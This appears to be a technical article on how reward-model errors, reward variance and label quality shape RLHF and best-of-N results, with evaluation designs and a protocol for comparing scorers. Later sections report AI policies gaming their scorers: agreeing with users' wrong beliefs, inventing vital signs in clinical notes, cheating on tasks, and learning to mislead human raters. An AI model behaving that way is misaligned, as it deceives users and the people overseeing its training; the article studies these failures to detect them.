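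Longer training doesn't fully close the gap with a KL penalty. When $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives the excellent response over 99.9% of the time under the sharp scorer and only 40% under the flat one.

Razin and colleagues measure this property by reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two sampled responses. In the example, it is 0.54 for the sharp scorer and 0.00027 for the flat one.

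Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. It assumes that the policy computes next-token probabilities with a softmax, as language models do, that scores lie between −1 and 1, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The time until the expected reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$ is then at least

$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{c}{\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{1/3}}$$

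where $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its weights. The theorem holds for any reward one cares to track, including the true reward, because a policy that barely moves can't improve by any measure.

The lookup table shows why variance matters. The squared length of the gradient is $\sum_y \pi(y)^2 (r(y)-\bar r)^2$, which can't exceed the variance because $\pi(y)^2 \le \pi(y)$. Low variance therefore means a small gradient at the start. The gradient could still grow as soon as the policy changes, so most of the proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too. The guarantee is weaker than the effect in the example, where the variance is about 2,000 times smaller but the bound on training time rises only 13-fold.

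Razin and colleagues also prove that, for lookup-table policies, training with a perfectly accurate scorer can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a scorer that gets almost every pair wrong can be fast. The second scorer rates one very good response far above the rest, which it ranks in reverse order. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often accurate scorers give a policy's responses nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues stress that high accuracy doesn't make a scorer bad for training.

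### Experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. ArmoRM, a public reward model, supplied the true reward. The researchers trained five scorers on different mixtures of response pairs from the policy and from UltraFeedback, all labelled by ArmoRM, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They normalised all scorers to a common scale.

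| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's own pairs | Accuracy, UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

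The compressed scorer raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate scorers did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained scorers did better than training on the true reward. This advantage was temporary because the true reward levelled off sooner with the trained scorers and could then fall. Accurate scorers also typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence.

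After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own pairs and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations come from only six scorers, and the compressed one strongly influences them. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own pairs put the other five in the same order, so either would have predicted their ranking equally well. The evidence that variance matters separately from accuracy therefore comes mainly from the compressed scorer. That comparison is clean because compression changed the distances between scores without changing any rankings, but nobody would choose to build such a scorer in practice.

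### Why the best scorer depends on the policy

The flat scorer in the invented example is flat only for a policy that has stopped writing gibberish. For a weaker policy that writes gibberish half the time and splits the other half equally among the remaining responses, the flat scorer's variance is 0.98 and the sharp scorer's is 0.57. The flat scorer also lowers the logit of gibberish almost twice as fast as the sharp scorer does. Once the gibberish has gone, the flat scorer's variance drops sharply and learning almost stops.

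Razin and colleagues prove a general version, in which one scorer raises true reward much faster for some starting policies and a second scorer does so for others, even though all those policies start with the same expected true reward. They then trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, and which scorer produced the largest gain in true reward depended on the policy. One scorer, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy. High variance speeds up learning of whatever the scorer rewards, and RM-Gemma-2B produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match.

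### When a correct score slows training

Even an accurate scorer with high variance can slow a policy's progress towards the best response. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, while a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%. The remaining 79% is spread over many bad responses worth −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the two advantages are similar, 1.62 and 1.42. But each advantage is multiplied by its response's probability, so the mediocre response's logit rises about 17 times as fast and the best response at first becomes less likely.

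Shang and colleagues prove that this detour can last arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Once nearly all the probability is on the mediocre response, the gradient almost vanishes. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, which they call a beneficial error, the policy moves straight towards the best one. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and responses that don't influence each other's logits. When the best and the mediocre response have similar internal representations, the detour doesn't necessarily stop the policy from reaching the best one.

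The same error would worsen best-of-N results. With 16 candidates from this policy, an accurate scorer selects the best response 15% of the time and the mediocre one 83%. If the scorer rates the mediocre response as low as the bad ones, it selects the mediocre one only 17% of the time and a bad one 68%. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal for best-of-N, which is not true of policy-gradient training on a limited budget.

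Other errors neither help nor harm training much. If a response scores below the policy's average, training generally doesn't make it more common, so its exact score hardly matters unless the response is actually one of the best. Errors on responses that the starting policy almost never gives also have little effect, although this guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues.

To test how much these effects matter in practice, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 public reward models, running each combination three times. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. A modified accuracy that does not penalise probably harmless mistakes usually correlated better, but still below 0.4. The theory therefore identifies real effects but does not yet explain most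 of the differences between scorers.

### The location of errors

Two scorers can have the same accuracy and the same average squared error and still lead to opposite results. Suppose half of a policy's responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are poor, with a true reward of 0. One scorer is right about everything except an unusual 1% of responses that are poor, which it scores at 2. The other is right about everything except an unusual 1% that are good, which it scores at −1. Both order 98% of good-poor pairs correctly, and both have a mean squared error of 0.04. The table shows how often the optimal KL-penalised policy gives a good response:

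| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Scorer that overrates 1% | Scorer that underrates 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so overrated responses come to dominate, while underrated ones disappear and are replaced by other good responses.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, turn this into a bound on regret. Let $J$ be the true reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi_G$ the policy that maximises it, and $\pi_r$ the policy that is optimal for the scorer. The regret is $J(\pi_G) - J(\pi_r)$. Now blend the scorer gradually into the true reward, and let $\pi_t$ be the optimal policy for $(1-t)\,r + t\,r_G$. Then

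$$J(\pi_G) - J(\pi_r) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^1 (1-t)\,\text{Var}_{\pi_t}(r - r_G)\,dt \;\le\; \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\text{Var}_{\rho}(r - r_G)$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of responses on which somebody measured the scorer's error, and $C$ is the coverage factor, the largest value of $\pi_t(y)/\rho(y)$ over all responses and all $t$. The equality shows that regret depends on errors along the path between the two optimal policies. The inequality is the price of measuring them somewhere else. (The bound uses the variance of the error because adding a constant to every score changes nothing.)

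With $\beta = 0.1$ and errors measured on the reference policy, $\text{Var}_\rho$ is 0.04 for both scorers in the example. The coverage factor is about 2 for the scorer that underrates and 100 for the one that overrates, because the latter's optimal policy almost always gives responses that made up 1% of the sample. The regret bounds are 0.4 and 20, while the actual regrets are 0.002 and 1.4. The bound is loose, but it distinguishes the two scorers, which accuracy and mean squared error cannot do.

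Stronger regularisation (a larger $\beta$) shrinks the factor $1/2\beta$ and keeps the policies on the path close to the reference policy, so that $C$ stays near 1. But it also reduces the possible gain. With $\beta = 1$, even a perfect scorer would raise the share of good responses only from 50% to 73%.

### Errors weighted by reward

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study the same problem when the scorer is a neural network trained on data. In their simplified model, a prompt and response together are a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, and the true reward depends on the vector's position along one hidden direction. A two-layer network first finds this direction and then fits the shape of the reward along it.

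Ordinary training minimises the average squared error on the reference distribution. For a policy that will be tilted towards high rewards, Higuchi and colleagues start instead from

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[e^{r_G(x)/\beta}\,\big(r_G(x) - r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

If we leave out the noise in the labels, each error gets the same exponential weight that the optimal policy for the true reward gives the response. A scorer can therefore have a low average error on reference data and still make large errors on the responses the optimised policy will produce.

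On its own, this weighted error ranks the two scorers in the example the wrong way round. It heavily penalises the one that underrates some good responses and barely penalises the one that overrates some poor ones. Higuchi and colleagues' bound therefore multiplies the weighted error by a coverage term. This term is enormous for the scorer that overrates, because the policy trained on it produces responses whose weights under the true reward are almost zero.

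In practice the true reward is unknown, so a developer might compute the weights from an existing scorer. The bound then gains another factor, which can grow as a power of $1/\beta$ when that scorer concentrates the weight on a small region. A lower $\beta$ brings the policy closer to the highest rewards but amplifies the errors in learning them, so the best $\beta$ depends on how much data the developer has. In this analysis, the network also needs a fairly high $\beta$ while it is finding the hidden direction, but $\beta$ can safely fall afterwards. All these results are upper bounds in a stylised model, with no experiments on language models.

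### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. The team used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. Training these reward models for different numbers of steps gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. In all nine combinations of criterion and T5 size, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

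Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate scorers had overfitted. But they measured accuracy on held-out test data, where ordinary overfitting would have lowered it. The scorers could still have become less accurate on the policy's own outputs, which would fit the shift in outputs that optimisation causes, but they didn't measure accuracy there.

Reward variance is another possible explanation, and the paper has some data on it for T5-small. The best scorer gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable ones for factuality. The paper's discussion describes the factuality rewards as more varied, which contradicts its own results. These figures measure variance during training rather than for the starting policy, so they are only a rough test. A beneficial error of the kind Shang and colleagues describe is also possible, but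 the data contain no evidence of one.

Chance could explain much of the pattern. The listed settings include a single random seed. If each combination had ten scorers and accuracy had no effect, there would be a 90% chance that the best policy in a given combination came from a scorer other than the most accurate one, and a 39% chance that this happened in all nine combinations. Such a result is therefore weak evidence that accuracy does harm.

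Another weakness is that three other reward models evaluated the policies, and their accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% were practically the same as those of the best scorers under test. A policy that improved in ways these models don't detect would look worse than it was. PPO also stopped whenever the KL divergence passed a threshold, so policies whose scorers moved them faster may have had less training.

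Like the PPO results for *RewardBench 2*, the experiments support the claim that the scorer with the highest test accuracy need not give the best policy. They don't establish that moderate accuracy is an advantage. Razin and colleagues provide better evidence for the first claim with their compressed scorer, because they changed only one property and trained each policy three times.

### Failing to learn and learning the wrong thing

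A policy can perform poorly because the scorer gave it too little signal to learn from, in which case its score hardly rises, or because the scorer rewarded the wrong behaviour, in which case its score rises but the true reward doesn't.

Lowering $\beta$ can improve the policy trained on one scorer and worsen the policy trained on the other. With the flat scorer, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the excellent response's share from 40% to 87%. With the scorer that overrates 1% of responses, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the share of good responses from 78% to 0.2%.

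Razin and colleagues tried to fix flat scorers by multiplying all the scores by a constant, but in preliminary experiments this didn't change the trends. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few samples, so when the true gradient is tiny, multiplying the scores mostly amplifies noise. They suggest sampling more responses per prompt, or training the reward model to leave wider margins between responses, but they tested neither.

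A policy stuck on mediocre responses may need a stricter reward. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one if each earned half credit, but learned both if only fully correct answers were rewarded. In some cases, however, partial credit worked and the strict reward failed. The policy also learns nothing from a strict reward if it never satisfies both constraints.

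If the policy is learning the wrong thing, fixing the scorer requires correct labels for the responses it overrates. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that labelling the reference policy's samples is an inefficient way to get them. In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's pre-optimisation answers still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to answers that were already right.

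An alternative, envelope sampling, starts from the policy optimal for the uncorrected scorer and gives extra weight to that policy's rarer responses. It assumes that the scorer is not too far from the truth. In the trivia experiment, half of the labels went to wrong answers under envelope sampling, and 256 labels reduced the error to 2.1%.

They also tested the method on clinical notes written by a 4-billion-parameter model, with a judge that rewarded completeness and so favoured notes with invented vital signs. Another language model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during DPO when the eight notes came from the reference policy, but fell to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. A stronger language model supplied the labels in place of physicians and also evaluated the final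 notes, so the experiment doesn't show whether physicians would agree.

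## Which evaluation designs capture the shift?

There are at least seven ways to test how a reward model will behave under optimisation. They use either the responses that optimisation selects or produces, or responses chosen to predict its result.

| Design | What stays fixed | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs from each checkpoint of the policy | Scorer and prompts | Loss of accuracy during training | Rare errors, and failures that an average hides | A training run and several hundred labels per checkpoint |
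| Large candidate pools, read as a curve over $N$ | Policy, prompts and candidates | The $N$ at which selection stops helping | Effects of training, and of any $N$ beyond the pool | A label for every candidate |
| Score and true reward plotted against KL divergence | Scorer, starting policy and optimiser | Where true reward peaks | One kind of failure growing while the average improves | Labels at many levels of optimisation |
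| A benchmark built to predict overoptimisation | Test responses | Fragile scorers, before any search or training | Weaknesses specific to the team's own policy | Over 500,000 scores per scorer to validate it, few to use it |
| Tail audit | Policy and candidates | Bad responses at the top of the ranking, and whether a smaller $N$ helps | Declines that stay above the pool's average | The same labelled pools, split in two |
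| Search for high-scoring bad responses | Scorer | Specific flaws | How often the policy would exploit them | Reading time or computation |
| Short training runs | Starting policy, prompts and settings | The combined effect of errors and learning speed | Late declines and small differences | Several runs per scorer and an independent evaluation |

### Labelled pairs from each checkpoint

A team can measure the scorer's accuracy on pairs of responses from checkpoints, the copies of the policy saved during training, as Ono and colleagues did with a gold scorer's labels. With 400 pairs per checkpoint, or 4,000 labels for ten checkpoints, an accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of about 4 points. This method requires a policy in training, so it is more useful for deciding when to stop training or retrain the scorer than for choosing a scorer. Pairs sampled before training are easier to collect,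 but Wen and colleagues found that using the policy's own responses at that stage didn't consistently improve prediction.

Average accuracy can hide an important kind of failure. Luo and colleagues pooled robot attempts from before and after training in one drawer experiment. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 81% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer attempt only 37% of the time. Reporting accuracy separately for each known kind of failure helps expose such gaps. Rare defects are harder to find this way because only about 2% of random pairs, or eight in 400, include a response from the top 1% of scores.

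### Candidate pools read as a curve

For best-of-N, a team can sample $K$ responses to each prompt, then label and score them all. Let $a_j$ be 1 if the response with the $j$-th lowest score is correct, and 0 if not. The average result over all the ways to draw $N$ responses from the pool is

$$\hat V_N = \sum_{j} a_j\, w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\binom{j}{N} - \binom{j-1}{N}}{\binom{K}{N}}$$

The weight $w_j$ is the probability that the response at rank $j$ is selected, which happens when all $N$ draws come from the lowest $j$ ranks but not all from the lowest $j-1$. If a pool has four responses and only the highest-scoring one is wrong, the estimate is 75% at $N = 1$, 50% at $N = 2$, 25% at $N = 3$ and 0% at $N = 4$. To get the curve for a second scorer, the team only has to score the same responses again.

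Frick and colleagues summarise these curves by their highest value and by their value at the largest $N$. The highest value is a poor measure of overoptimisation because it leaves out whatever happens after the peak. The value at the largest $N$ is the least certain because each prompt then contributes only one winner. With 500 prompts, its margin of error can reach 4.4 points.

The choice of prompts matters too. Frick and colleagues mostly discarded prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. This filter makes scorers easier to tell apart but exaggerates how much the choice of scorer matters in ordinary use. It also leaves out the questions that the policy almost never gets right, where a high-scoring wrong answer has the fewest correct answers to compete with.

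A plot can give some warning of what happens beyond the pool. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of incorrect responses that score above $s$, against $s$. If the error is independent of correctness, a line that keeps steepening indicates a light tail, and a wider search should continue to help. A straight line indicates a plateau, and a line that flattens indicates an eventual return to the average. They didn't try this on the public pools, which have only 32 responses per prompt. Even with larger pools, the plot can't rule out a change in the tail at higher scores.

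### The tail audit

Gui and colleagues' tail audit used the same kind of pool to decide whether to limit $N$. They split the prompts in half, with each policy's responses divided equally between the halves. In the first half, they compared the average accuracy of each prompt's four highest-scoring responses with that of all 32. If the top four were less accurate, the audit capped $N$ at whichever of eight values from 1 to 32 had the highest $\hat V_N$ in that half. They then used the second half to test whether the cap did better than $N = 32$.

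The second half is needed because the best of eight noisy estimates tends to be too high. If all eight budgets were equally good and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest estimate would be about 2.8 points too high on average.

Gui and colleagues checked that the audit can catch a bad scorer by running it on NaiveVerbosityModel, a deliberately shallow scorer. The four responses this scorer ranked highest were worse than average on all five tasks, and the cap clearly helped on three. For real reward models, using the top two or eight responses instead of the top four predicted failures almost equally well. Plain accuracy on the same pools also predicted failures almost as well, so a team that already has labelled pools should both run the audit and compute accuracy.

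The audit can miss a decline because it compares the top responses with the average response, not with the best point on the curve. If the average response is correct 50% of the time and best-of-N accuracy reaches 80% before falling to 60%, the top responses are still better than average, so the audit leaves $N$ at 32. A team that can accept some unnecessary caps on $N$ could skip the condition and always use the best $N$ from the first half.

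### How many labels the top of the ranking needs

Human labels are too expensive for a full pool, but a team can label only the responses that matter. Suppose it wants to know how often responses in the top 1% of scores are wrong, to within 10 percentage points. With $n$ independent labels and an error rate of $p$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The number of labels needed for a given margin of error is largest at $p = 0.5$, where a margin of 0.10 requires 96 labels, or roughly 100. To get 100 responses in the top 1% by score, the team has to generate and score about 10,000, but it only has to label those 100. If it labelled responses at random instead, it would need about 10,000 labels to get the same number from the top 1%.

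| Band of scores | Margin of error | Labels | Scored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10 points | 100 | 1,000 |
| Top 1% | 10 points | 100 | 10,000 |
| Top 1% | 5 points | 400 | 40,000 |
| Top 0.1% | 10 points | 100 | 100,000 |

Best-of-N mostly depends on the top $1/N$ or so of the ranking. A wider search therefore requires more scored responses but no more labels.

The formula assumes independent labels. Labels are close to independent if a team samples 100 responses to each of 100 prompts and labels the highest-scoring one for each prompt. Sampling 1,000 responses to each of ten prompts and labelling the top ten for each also yields 100 labels, but answers to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. If their correlation is 0.5, those 100 labels give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 23 points.

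To find out whether the top band is worse than average, the team also needs to label about 100 random responses, and the difference then has a margin of error of about 14 points. Detecting a large defect takes far fewer labels. If 90% of a scorer's top responses are supposed to be correct, five wrong ones in a row would happen by chance only once in 100,000 tries. But even if 100 labelled responses are all correct, the error rate could still be as high as 3%.

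### Overoptimisation as a single number

A plot of reward model score and true reward against KL divergence works for trained policies as well as for best-of-N. Estimating a trained policy's divergence requires token probabilities from both that policy and the reference policy. A plot with ten points and 400 labels per point requires 4,000 labels.

Distance from the initial policy is little help in judging whether a policy has gone wrong. Luo and colleagues' policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often, but they ended about as far from the initial policy as policies trained on rewards that didn't increase this error. Success also rose, so the plot needs a separate line for each kind of failure.

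Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduced the plot to one number. They fitted the best-of-N formula of Gao, Schulman and Hilton to the true reward, giving a curve $f$, and to the scorer's own score, giving a curve $g$. With $x = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and $k$ as the end of the measured range, the degree of overoptimisation is

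$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

It is zero when the score and the true reward rise together, and it grows as they separate.

The name is slightly misleading, because $\gamma$ also counts gains in true reward that are smaller than they appear, so it can be large even when the true reward never falls. In the Gaussian model, where a share $\rho^2$ of the apparent gain is real, $\gamma = (1-\rho^2)/\rho^2$. A scorer with 75% accuracy has $\rho^2 = 1/2$ and therefore $\gamma = 1$, even though a wider search always raises the expected true reward.

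Kim and colleagues measured $\gamma$ for 14 public reward models on 500 competition problems, using answer correctness as the true reward. The $\gamma$ values predicted best-of-64 results well and accounted for more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. But measuring $\gamma$ required each reward model to rate 1,024 responses per problem, so the team looked for a small benchmark that would predict it.

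The comparison covered 16 designs, all on the same problems. The table shows how much some of these designs explained of the variation in $\gamma$ between scorers ($r^2$), for two policies. Each time, the scorer had to rate the correct solution above every incorrect one.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | $r^2$, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | $r^2$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | One from a GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
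| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from the same GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

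The first row shows how the original *RewardBench* tests mathematics. Its human solutions average 219 tokens and skip steps, while the machine-written ones average 407, so a scorer can tell them apart without checking any mathematics. Rewriting the human solutions reduces this difference. Taking incorrect solutions from many models helped even more, and restyling a single mistake worked much less well than collecting different mistakes.

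*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, which presents the RewardMATH benchmark, also recommends comparing each correct solution with many incorrect ones. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while *RewardBench* scores correlated only weakly.

Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark solely to match $\gamma$. One design had an $r^2$ close to 0.9 with $\gamma$ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another reached 0.83 with PPO results. The warning is sensible, but this evidence is weak. With 14 scorers, the usual 95% confidence interval for an $r^2$ of 0.74 runs from about 0.37 to 0.91, so the order of the two designs could be due to chance. All the results also come from mathematics, where everyone agrees on which answer is correct.

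### Searching for bad responses that score highly

A team can look for a scorer's failures directly instead of estimating how often they occur. It can read the highest-scoring responses in an existing pool, edit good responses so that they become wrong but keep their style, or train a model to produce high-scoring responses and inspect the results. When a team is comparing two scorers, the best place to start is with responses that one ranks near the top and the other near the bottom.

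A search can prove that a flaw exists, but the team still has to work out whether the policy would exploit it. Suppose a certain kind of bad response has probability $p$ under the reference policy and scores $\Delta$ higher than ordinary responses. The optimal KL-penalised policy multiplies its odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so it takes over more than half of the outputs when

$$\Delta > \beta \log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

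With $\beta = 0.1$ and $p$ at one in a million, an advantage of 1.4 is enough. Best-of-256 would almost never find this flaw, because only about one search in 3,900 would contain such a response. A PPO run also has to sample one before it can reinforce it, so the formula describes the limit of training, not a short run. Here $p$ is the total probability of all responses of one kind, such as those that claim to have run a test that wasn't run, because any exact long text has a tiny probability even if its flaw is common.

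Luo and colleagues made this kind of forecast without a search. They proposed that a failure becomes more common if it scores higher than the attempts it could replace, and this rule held in all nine studies where they tested it. To use the rule, someone must first identify the kind of failure, and the initial policy must produce it at least occasionally. If a search finds no failures, it may only have been run in the wrong places.

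### Short training runs

The most direct test is to train the same policy on each reward model and have someone independent judge the results. This can reveal effects that no fixed set of responses can show, such as a policy learning slowly from a reward model that ranks responses well, but it is expensive. Frick and colleagues generated 128,000 responses for their nine DPO runs and collected 12,190 votes, and they tested no more reward models because of the cost. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll needed about three days on eight A100 GPUs for each PPO run with long texts.

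Training runs with the same scorer can end differently, so comparing two scorers takes several runs with each. A permutation test can be used to work out how many. If scorers A and B were equally good, every way of dividing the runs between them would be equally likely. With three runs per scorer there are 20 ways, so even if all of A's runs beat all of B's, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The lowest possible p-value falls to 0.03 with four runs each and 0.008 with five. Luo and colleagues trained five policies on Robometer and five on task completion, and got this minimum of 0.008 for the difference in wrong-drawer attempts.

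As a control, the team also trained on task completion, with the same starting policy, optimiser and training budget. Without these runs, they couldn't have told whether the wrong-drawer attempts came from the scorer or from training in general. Such a control is worth the extra runs when the true reward is available for training.

### A protocol for choosing between two scorers

Suppose a team has one policy to improve and two scorers, A and B, with similar benchmark accuracy. It can start the same way whatever the optimisation method:

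1. Write down what counts as a good response, how to count responses that exploit a loophole in the task, and the smallest difference in quality that would affect the decision.
2. Collect prompts like those the finished system will receive, and reserve half of them for the final comparison.
3. Sample pairs of responses from the starting policy and have both scorers rank the same pairs.
4. Label only the pairs on which the scorers disagree. If they disagree on 200 of 1,000 pairs and A is right on 120 of those, B is right on the other 80. A is then 4 points more accurate, because every other pair counts equally for both.
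5. Read the highest-scoring responses for each scorer and list the kinds of failure among them.

For best-of-N, the team continues with candidate pools:

1. Choose the largest $N$ that the system might use, and sample at least that many responses to each prompt.
2. On the first half of the prompts, choose an $N$ for each scorer. If a program can check the answers, use the full curve. Otherwise, label the winners at a few values of $N$.
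3. On 400 reserved prompts, label A's winner, B's winner and one random response, without telling the labellers which is which. This takes at most 1,200 labels. If each scorer's winners are correct about 70% of the time, the difference between them has a margin of about 6 points.
4. Use the better scorer at its chosen $N$, and don't raise $N$ later without a new test. If neither scorer beats the random response, use neither.

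For DPO, the main risk is what the policy does outside the labelled pairs:

1. Build the training pairs exactly as in the planned run. If the chosen response is the best of 16 samples, label some of these winners too, because the scorer is then doing a best-of-16 search before DPO begins.
2. Train a policy on each scorer's pairs, with the same prompts and the same few values of $\beta$, and save checkpoints.
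3. Use the first half of the prompts to pick the best checkpoint for each scorer, and compare these two on the reserved prompts. If the better policy wins 56% of comparisons, the team needs about 540 votes, not counting ties, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
4. Look for kinds of response that are common after training but absent from the pairs, and label some of them.
5. If the team plans further rounds with fresh samples, repeat the accuracy check on the new pairs before each round.

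For PPO, the team has to check whether each scorer provides a useful signal and where that signal leads:

1. Put both scorers on a common scale and measure the variance of their scores on each prompt's responses. A scorer with very low variance may teach too slowly.
2. Compare each kind of failure's average score with that of the responses it could replace. Failures that score higher are likely to grow.
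3. Train at least four short runs per scorer under the same settings, with a control on the true reward if possible.
4. At each checkpoint, label a sample of responses and plot the score, the true reward and each kind of failure against KL divergence.
5. Compare the scorers at their best checkpoints if the team will monitor true quality in the real run, and at the end of training if it won't.
6. Extend the better scorer's run and keep labelling, because a short run can end before the true reward starts to fall.

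A team that can do only one PPO run per reward model can still notice a collapse, but it should treat a small difference between two reward models' results as a tie.

### Who can label optimised outputs?

Every design except the benchmark depends on labels for the team's own outputs, and optimisation can make those outputs harder to judge. A label source that is accurate on ordinary responses may not be accurate on responses from a policy trained to get high scores.

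Checkable answers are the safest source, provided the final check is stricter than the one used in training. For example, if training rewards programs that pass two easy tests, the evaluation should use tests that the policy hasn't trained on. Evaluators must also decide how to count successes obtained by cheating. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, reported in June 2026 that its time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating.

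For open-ended tasks, a gold scorer is the cheapest substitute for the true reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold scorer much larger than the scorer under test, to imitate human preferences, which are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But the difference in size doesn't make the two scorers' errors independent. Suppose the true reward has variance 1, and the tested scorer's error has two parts, each with variance 0.5, only one of which the gold scorer shares. If the reward and both parts of the error are independent and Gaussian, then on average half of any increase in the tested score is real, but the gold score rises by three quarters of the increase. More labels from the same gold scorer wouldn't correct this overestimate.

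A well-chosen gold scorer can still be useful. Kim and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ once with correct answers and once with a gold scorer, and the same benchmark designs performed best. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the $r^2$ values were nearly identical. But they picked this gold scorer because it gave the best results with best-of-64, and a team without checkable answers can't choose one that way.

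Human raters also make mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with 150 hours of human evaluation. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a policy on a reward model learned from human preferences. Raters judged the models' programs and their answers to questions about long stories, before and after this training. The models didn't get better at either task, but the rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the questions and 18% on the programs.

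Such a change can look like progress. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and raters approve 80% of the correct ones. If training raises their approval of wrong answers from 30% to 50%, the overall approval rate rises from 55% to 65% with no change in correctness. A team can correct for this if it knows both approval rates, since the share of correct answers is

$$\frac{\text{overall approval} - \text{approval of wrong answers}}{\text{approval of correct answers} - \text{approval of wrong answers}}$$

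This gives 70% for the trained policy with the raters' error rates from before training, and the true 50% with the rates from after training. The team therefore has to measure those error rates again on the trained policy's outputs, using questions with known answers.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far the original experiment's results apply to ordinary training. They found that its code cut the stories to 482 tokens, so in the vast majority of cases the policy lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy that could take longer texts, and let it reason before answering, the score and the true accuracy rose together.

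When they reintroduced the missing-text problems in this new setup, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall during training. The missing text therefore can't be the only reason for the original decline, and the older model or the lack of reasoning may have contributed. They re-ran only one of the three original settings and didn't repeat the human study. The original team replied that cutting texts is common in practice and that real raters often don't have time to check a long source.

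The original result is therefore good evidence that raters can get worse at judging a trained policy, but weak evidence that this usually happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. Either way, raters in an evaluation should have the source text, enough time to check it and, for programs, a way to run them.

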